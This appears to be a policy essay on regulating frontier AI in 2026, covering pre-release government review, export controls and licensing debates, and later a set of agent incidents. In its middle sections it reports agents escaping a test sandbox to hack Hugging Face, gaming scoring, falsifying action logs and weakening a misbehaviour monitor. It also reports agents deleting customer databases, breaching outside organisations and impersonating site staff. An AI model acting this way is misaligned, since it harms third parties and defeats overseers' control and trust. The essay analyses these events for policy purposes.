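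A shortage of capital is an obvious rival explanation. A European start-up that cannot raise billions of dollars will struggle to compete with OpenAI under any law. Electricity is another, since training and running frontier models take huge amounts of it, and companies prefer to build data centres where power is cheap and grid connections are quick. Both problems would remain if the EU repealed Article 55.

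Britain offers a partial test, because it left the EU before the AI Act but kept its own version of the GDPR. If British developers attracted much more investment than comparable French and German ones after 2024, that would be evidence against the AI Act in particular. The test is only partial because British companies that sell models in the EU must obey the Act too. More direct evidence would come from a European developer that had enough money and power to train a frontier model but abandoned the project or moved abroad because of the cost of complying with Article 55.

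## Licensing and government review before release

The EU's AI Act lets developers release a model without the government's permission, which a licensing system would require. Sam Altman asked for such a system in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors proposed safety standards for frontier models and an authority to enforce them, possibly by "licensing the deployment and potentially the development" of the models. Many of them had ties to OpenAI or Google, as Howard (2023) pointed out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and told senators that requiring government approval before release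 would be "disastrous".

### From a voluntary review to a compulsory one

In spring 2026 some of President Trump's officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, a draft order in May would have invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before sharing them with anyone else. Trump cancelled the signing. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

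On June 2 he signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which shortened the period to 30 days. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and codebreaking, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. A developer can let the government examine a covered model before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

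Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law in a way that closely resembled refusing a licence. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive had reportedly warned the Treasury Secretary about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Dario Amodei to withdraw both models, but he refused because he thought the flaw was too narrow to justify it. After the order, Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.

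Officials lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He added that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

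HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review process is after these events. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next release, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had vetted. OpenAI agreed, though it had not planned any such limit, and Altman complained about "the government picking the customers". A developer has a strong reason to accept a voluntary request when it has just seen the government take a rival's best products off the market.

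Some members of Congress want to give the government explicit power to intervene. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on November 10. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

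The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, so the review would work much like a licence. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This default would protect companies from indefinite delay, though it also means an overworked NSA would let through models it hadn't finished checking.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether the government should be able to block the release of a frontier model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that frontier models should have to pass tests and audits, as aeroplanes do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail. OpenAI had just proposed an evaluator that could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

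### Who gains from a barrier to entry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Apart from money, he argued, established firms most want the government to keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and had not allowed a new major airline since 1938.

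Stigler's explanation was that a rule often gives large benefits to a few firms and spreads its costs thinly over many people. Suppose a rule adds $5 to each of 100 million air fares a year. Few passengers will fight over $5, but the airlines share $500 million, so they hire lobbyists and donate to politicians who support the rule. Would-be competitors have little influence because many of them do not exist yet.

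An AI licence could produce the same result even if legislators created it purely out of fear of a catastrophe. The new agency would need people who understand frontier models, and would find most of them at the companies it regulates. Those companies would suggest tests that fit their own methods. Officials would expect blame for a disaster but not for a start-up that never launched, so they would tend to add requirements and rarely remove any.

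The delay may hurt a newcomer more than the fees do. Suppose a review costs $5 million and takes two months. OpenAI can go on selling its previous model while it waits. A start-up that has no product on the market and spends $10 million a month has to spend another $20 million before it earns anything. If it has raised $100 million from investors, the fee and the delay together use up a quarter of that money.

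Amodei's proposal includes a compute threshold, according to Fudan University. Such a threshold would protect most start-ups from this, but not a company about to catch up with the leaders, which is the kind of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, worries more about who will hold power than about prices. He thinks society can live with some regulatory capture if AI is an ordinary technology, so his argument concerns AI that becomes enormously powerful. He argues that because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, a regulator who insists on safety will allow the public only restricted access, for example through a chatbot. Employees of a few companies will keep full access and can use it to build better models and influence what everyone else reads. Ambitious people will then try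 to steal the models, take over the companies, or get themselves appointed to the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard is right that licensing would add to the concentration of power, but much of that concentration has happened without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private by choice, and few rivals can afford to match their spending. Licensing makes things worse only if it stops someone who would otherwise have built or published a comparable model. Without it, the few companies Howard fears would also face one less check. His argument is therefore stronger against licensing the development of models than against a short review of the most capable ones.

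Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do no harm until someone uses them. The attacks that AI agents carried out during testing in 2026 are evidence against this. A licence required only for release would come too late to prevent such attacks.

### Whether the warnings are a corporate scheme

Some critics suspect that AI companies made up the danger, or at least exaggerate it, for profit. Alexander describes three versions of this theory. In one, the companies are advertising, because a product powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds capable of doing office work. In another, they want to distract people from present harms. In the most popular version, they want regulatory capture, and hope people will conclude that AI is so dangerous that only a few well-connected companies can be trusted with it.

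Alexander replies that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. A plot to promote OpenAI's products does not explain why he would risk that much money to criticise the company.

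Company leaders also had these worries before they had much to sell. Amodei said on a podcast in 2017, while working at OpenAI, that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

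This evidence refutes the claim that the companies invented the danger, but sincere people may still support rules that favour their own firms. In the economist Bruce Yandle's classic illustration from 1983, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they made money selling alcohol illegally when legal sales stopped.

In AI, the same person can sincerely support a rule and benefit from it. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that the technology is very dangerous and that her own staff are unusually careful. She will naturally favor a rule that leaves frontier development to companies like hers, and she can argue for it honestly. A legislator can therefore learn very little from her sincerity about whether the rule is good.

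Amodei's proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own models. When the government blocked two of them, Anthropic still accepted that the government should have this power, but asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This counts against the idea that he wants a rule that binds only his rivals, though he could also expect the rule to hurt them more in the long run. OpenAI, by contrast, turned against licensing, which it would have had less reason to do if licensing clearly benefited the market leaders.

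### Whether officials could judge a model

In a 2024 law review essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, argued that many proposals for regulating AI are impractical because the necessary technical methods do not exist or because no agency has the staff and expertise to apply them. A licensing agency needs a standard, a test that shows whether a model meets it, and people who can judge the quality of the test. Without these, officials can only trust the developer's evidence or decide arbitrarily.

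The June dispute showed how easily officials can choose an impossible standard. The White House first said it would allow the two Anthropic models back only if the company guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Lau and colleagues report that security experts doubted any company could promise this, and that officials dropped the demand within weeks. Dean Ball, who was the main author of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate models and any moderate response when it finds a problem.

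The opposite danger is that officials depend on the company they are supposed to check. Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The case shows that an agency with decades of experience can miss a fatal flaw when the manufacturer understands the product much better than the agency. Flying is still extremely safe, so the case does not discredit aviation regulation as a whole.

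Thirty days is also very short for some of the questions the NSA would have to answer. In the trial of whether AI helps novices do biological laboratory work, the laboratory stage alone took eight weeks. Even with the extension, repeating it would leave only four days to recruit participants and analyse the results. The NSA could more easily test a model's hacking ability, which is closer to its own work and does not require a biology laboratory.

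The number of reviews could also become a problem, because substantial changes to a model trigger a new review. If developers released 30 covered models a year and substantially updated each of them four times, the agency would have to do 150 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, about 12 would be in progress at any time.

Government review is still possible. AISI, the British institute, has shown that a government can hire people who are good at testing frontier models. Gottheimer argues that private testers could not replace government reviewers, because they lack security clearances. But measuring a model's ability is easier than deciding how much ability is too much, so governments are better prepared to demand access to a model than to decide whether the public may use it.

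### What drug approval shows

The United States has had a strict approval system for new drugs for decades. In 1960 a drug company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, refused to approve it and kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. In other countries, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The United States had very few cases because of Kelsey's refusal.

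Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the ones that reached the market noticeably more effective. Patients who would have recovered with one of the missing drugs are much harder to identify than the children thalidomide harmed, so officials face little pressure on their behalf.

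There is better evidence on the harm caused by delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers and finish reviews sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. On these figures the FDA had been too slow. However, the study compares fast reviews with slow ones, so it does not show that patients would be better off with no reviews.

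Speed can also make a review worse. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, the NSA might also rush decisions as a deadline approached. Missing the deadline would be worse than it is for drugs, because a drug stays off the market when the FDA is late, while the AI bill would allow the release.

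AI models differ from drugs in ways that weaken the comparison. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but developers keep changing their models, and users connect them to new tools. Drug trials also work because the side effects appear in the people who take the drug. A trial with 3,000 patients would probably reveal a serious reaction that affects one in 500, but testing a model on 3,000 ordinary users would not reveal a danger that comes from one capable terrorist among its 100 million users.

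Rejecting a bad drug protects a country's patients whatever other countries do, but blocking a dangerous American model would not protect Americans from an equally capable Chinese one.

A short review is easier to defend for AI than for drugs in one respect, because people waiting for a new model can use the previous one, while a patient waiting for a new drug may die. But if a typical new model is worth $5 billion a year more to its users and developer than the model it replaces, a 30-day delay costs about $400 million, and 20 such delays a year cost about $8 billion. To be worth that, the reviews would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. A government that believed the superforecasters' estimates of the risk could not justify the reviews, but one that feared a much larger catastrophe might.

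If the NSA examined a model while the company was still doing its own final tests, most of the delay would disappear. A bill could encourage this by starting the 30 days when a company provides a nearly finished version, with a brief check of any later changes.

### Whether governments would misuse the power

Some people accept that AI is very dangerous and still do not want governments to control it. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of its victims would live in other countries or be harmed after the next election. Politicians do, he argues, have strong reasons to build weapons and to please well-organised groups. He points to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations and still raced each other to build bombs.

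Tabarrok also warns that officials can turn a successful campaign against its own goals. American environmentalists won a law in 1970 that requires the government to study the environmental effects of its projects, and he argues that the law now holds up wind and solar farms while exempting oil and gas. At Altman's 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

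Kokotajlo replied that supporters of regulation know how often it fails, but want to try it because they expect a worse outcome without it. He compared it to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. The comparison works only if disaster is that likely without regulation. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people who put the chance of disaster at 10% should worry more about the risks of regulation. He thought strict regulation had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either by leading to a totalitarian government or because governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe.

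The two men disagree less about specific measures. Kokotajlo opposed a general increase in AI regulation and thought that rules based on testing models and fixing the problems found carried a serious risk of regulatory capture. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret project. If such a rule covered military work, it would also make it harder for a government to build powerful AI in secret, but Tabarrok's nuclear example suggests that governments would try to exempt that work.

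Two disputes between Anthropic and the Trump administration make the fear that officials would misuse licensing power more concrete. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). An official who could also block Anthropic's next model would have had a much stronger threat, and could have presented the block as a safety decision.

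The other dispute is over export controls. There is no public evidence that Commerce imposed them to punish Anthropic, and the government gave a security reason. But a security researcher quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said the supposed jailbreak consisted of "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Outsiders could not easily check who was right, because the government had not announced any standard for the model to meet.

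These events count against both giving officials more discretion and leaving the law as it is. The government took two models off the market without any licensing statute. Commerce used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, a power it had previously applied to shipments of computer chips to China, according to Just Security. An essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that it is still unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible, so a future president could probably do the same.

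A licensing law could therefore limit the government's power as well as add to it. To limit that power, the law would have to state which abilities justify blocking a model, require officials to give written reasons, and let the developer appeal quickly to a judge. It would also have to stop officials from using export controls when they cannot meet the law's conditions. Otherwise, companies would have to satisfy the licensing agency and could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

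There is currently a good case for requiring developers to give the government access to models before release, at least to test their hacking ability, and a weaker case for giving it broad power to block releases. The reviews under the June order could help settle whether the NSA should have that power. If the agency examined 50 models and found serious dangers in five of them that the developers had missed, Congress would have good reason to make its recommendations binding. If it found nothing new, or if officials used the reviews to win concessions on unrelated matters such as military contracts, the critics would have the better argument. Outsiders would need at least a summary of the results to judge, but the order does not require the government to publish one.

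## What the 2026 agent incidents show

A government review before release covers a model only when it is nearly finished. Most of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened earlier, while companies were still training or testing their models. They involved AI agents, models that can use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents from several companies entered computer systems that nobody had authorised them to use.

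### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents worked in a "sandbox", an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from helping with attacks, to measure the models' full ability.

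OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 made up 22% of all the exercises but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved exercise as a solved one.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found that they could leave messages in a software store they all used. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents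 seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

A research model that OpenAI did not plan to sell carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took passwords and copied four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. The agents also misused customer accounts at two other companies.

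Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it the next day. It had missed or underestimated several earlier signs.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of its incident response still did not know how significant the board was |
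| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents exploring the internal network | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of the software store | OpenAI took the store offline, closed the known gaps and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged ExploitGym agents again | OpenAI stopped the test and traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents the next day |

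The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, two weeks after the on-call staff's decision.

### Other incidents

Anthropic began checking the records of its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found three cases, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). One model entered a company's live database, another scanned about 9,000 targets, and another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The package was available for about an hour, but the agent used a password the package had exposed to enter a security company's systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. The tests were misconfigured and went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).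 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered another OpenAI case. They found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It then began publishing incident reports voluntarily. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October batch that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the cases critical, but had taken months to find or disclose them.

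California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's agents attacked foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. IBTimes UK reports that the alleged targets include Australian government websites. California also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had made only 27 cases public. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations.

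In October Trajectory Labs, a research company outside Google, instructed roughly 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to stop or give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test, looking for administrators' passwords and private records. They also posed as Epoch AI staff. Epoch AI noticed, set up a decoy, and counted 36,411 requests to it in three hours. Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and found the real site again. The story reached the press 27 days after the first probes, on November 16, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

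### Whether the models or the tests were to blame

Safety researchers have warned for years that a system trained to earn a high score may learn to cheat, deceive whoever checks its work, and gain access it was not meant to have. OpenAI's agents did all of these things. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI found that cheating increased during training because training rewarded it. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it instead and received a good score.

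Advocates of regulation worry that more capable agents will do the same things with much worse results. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Dario Amodei predicted in September that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July attack does not establish that timetable.

The essay in the Breakthrough Journal offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI unknowingly rewarded cheating, gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured sandbox, and deliberately disabled its standard safeguards. Human hackers had known many of the agents' methods for decades. The essay compares such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something fails. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, put the chance of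 an existential catastrophe from AI "near zero" four months after the attack on his company, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

Both sides accept most of the facts about the July incidents but disagree about how much agents would misbehave in other conditions. The 47-to-1 ratio supports the critics, because it suggests that removing the impossible exercises would have prevented most of the misbehaviour. But people regularly give software impossible tasks, often without realising it. In May OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open. The agent tried to break through the restriction on internet access, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. The critics are therefore wrong that every prominent incident came from a test of a model's limits, although the spreadsheet task was part of training.

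The incidents have also made people too quick to blame AI. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators instead found a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a fault linked to installing a router.

### Whether commercial products are safe

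The Breakthrough Journal essay also claims there is "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment" in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This is mostly true of break-ins, since OpenAI's agents lacked their normal safeguards and Anthropic's were in misconfigured tests. The Epoch AI case might be an exception if Trajectory Labs was using Google's model as customers receive it.

The claim is weaker for other kinds of harm. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files and entire databases without their consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. A business that loses its database would reasonably call that dangerous, but OpenAI has a stronger commercial reason to prevent deletions than to prevent attacks on strangers, because customers who lose their files can leave.

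OpenAI's agents have also caused trouble during ordinary work inside the company. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that, while doing two coding tasks, the agents weakened a system that monitors agents for misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

The critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the attack. Giving the agents the instructions and software setup of OpenAI's commercial products could reduce their tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in July. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If the safeguards cut misbehavior from one task in 100 to one in 10,000, agents given a million similarly tempting tasks a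 day would still misbehave on 100 of them. Most customers' tasks are much less tempting than ExploitGym, so the real number should be lower, but nobody has published it.

### Why the case for rules survives either explanation

Hugging Face had no part in the test, but it had to replace passwords and reconstruct about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents. That work was an externality of the test, whether the agents were following bad habits from training or something more worrying was happening. A company in Hugging Face's position has reason to want rules about where developers test agents, even if nobody knows why the agents acted as they did.

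Bonta's lawsuit relies on an explanation much like the critics'. He dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, also rejects the predictions of doom, but in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) he argues that AI companies will drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. He doubts that the Trump administration could regulate them competently, but that is not an objection to regulation itself.

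Governments already regulate other dangerous experiments without settling whether the thing being studied has intentions. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, for example, have to register and pass inspections.

The externality argument supports rules about containment, but does not by itself justify slowing AI development. Critics think secure sandboxes and better training would solve most of the problem. Stronger measures may be necessary if, as advocates expect, models keep getting better at escaping.

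### What companies did without being forced

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. By July 25 it had stopped training and using the research model responsible. It invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and gave them over a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. These actions count in favour of voluntary safety work, since American law probably did not require most of them.

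OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and excluded its own response and its plans for preventing another attack. It could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes otherwise. METR admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but an official accident investigator would not depend on such invitations.

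Voluntary disclosure was slower when the public did not already know about an incident. Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI confessed, and outside researchers exposed the posts on the German wiki. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had worked constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

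### What existing law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a company can intend what its software does.

Hugging Face would probably have a better chance suing for negligence. OpenAI has published a detailed account of the attack, and the June alert suggests that its staff could have foreseen trouble. But American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. Hugging Face might also hesitate to sue OpenAI, which is one of its customers. A lawsuit over the wiki is unlikely, since the wiki receives only two edits a year.

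A state can sue even when victims do not. California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, and of breaking the state's unfair competition law. The second claim partly alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising secure tests, so a company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on that ground. California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, although it could count many more violations. A court order to make testing safer would matter much more to OpenAI than a penalty of that size.

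The lawsuit weakens the claim that AI companies operate outside the law. It also shows how long it can take to enforce existing law. California sued four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide what a careful company should have done in June.

### What a new law could have added

A containment law could have required OpenAI to have outsiders try to break its sandbox before it tested hacking ability with the safeguards off. It could also have required an automatic stop when agents left the permitted environment. If the June alert had stopped the test, OpenAI might have understood the message board before the July attack. But the law would have helped only if someone enforced it, because a company can break a law just as California alleges OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

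Faster reporting could have helped other companies. Anthropic started looking for its own incidents two days after hearing about OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission by late May, eight weeks before the company's announcement. If they had reported it then, and a regulator had warned other developers, Anthropic might have found its problems much earlier. A report that the government kept confidential would not have had this effect. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

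Investigators also need evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep information such as an agent's reasoning and tool use, and give it to investigators on request. Under such a rule, investigators could decide which dates to examine.

These duties could do harm if legislators designed them badly. According to the Iowa Attorney General, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states responded to the July attack by asking OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to it until the company could show that it could run them responsibly. A long halt would leave OpenAI knowing less about the hacking ability of models it might later sell. Punishing every incident a company reports would also encourage it to look less carefully for incidents. American aviation regulators address a similar problem by sparing pilots some penalties if they promptly report an unintentional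 mistake.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The 80 losses of control are hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agents did. Eighty in 100,000 hours of agent activity would be one every 1,250 hours, while 80 in 100 million hours would be one every 1.25 million. Aviation regulators count accidents per flight hour for this reason. Developers should also count failed attempts to escape, because a better sandbox can reduce successful escapes while the agents try just as often. If more capable models made more attempts per hour on the same tasks, that would support advocates of regulation.

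OpenAI closed the first message board in early July and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, but agents had created a new one by the next day. OpenAI then improved security further, but another agent allegedly escaped during a training run on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California says that OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the run continue for two hours. Both cases show that repairs to the sandbox were not enough, but they do not show whether changes to training would work. If attempts almost disappear once OpenAI stops rewarding cheating, the critics were largely right about the cause.

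An outside group should also repeat the July test with normal safeguards on. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in July, the 700 that joined the attack were 3.5% of them. After a hundredfold reduction, about seven in 20,000 would still attack. A trial with 1,000 agents would probably find none, so it could not be used to distinguish a hundredfold reduction from complete safety. The trial should include ordinary tasks, such as spreadsheets with missing files, because customers are much more likely to assign those than hacking exercises.

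Researchers could also run agents in a secure copy of the internet, telling half of them that it is simulated and the other half that it is real. If only the first group attacked, incidents like Anthropic's would mostly reflect confusing instructions. If both groups attacked equally often, clearer instructions would do little to protect future targets like Hugging Face.

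## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Secure sandboxes and prompt reporting of incidents would make testing safer, but they wouldn't limit how fast companies could build more capable models. From July 2026, several groups, including the heads of leading AI companies, asked for such a limit.

### What each proposal asks

In July, thousands of AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Going by that wording, the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI research done by AI, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

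In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a plan for the United States. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists its four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
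- a lag, such as nine months, on the models a company may use for AI research
- a cap on existential risk, such as 1% per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

The second option would let a company use at most 5% of its computing power to make models more capable. The cap is looser than it sounds, because if three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for a year, the combined risk would be about 30%.

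On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though he gave no figure for those limits. Last, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

His November sequel did specify a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)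 reports. These limits would apply to AI's capabilities rather than the pace of its development.

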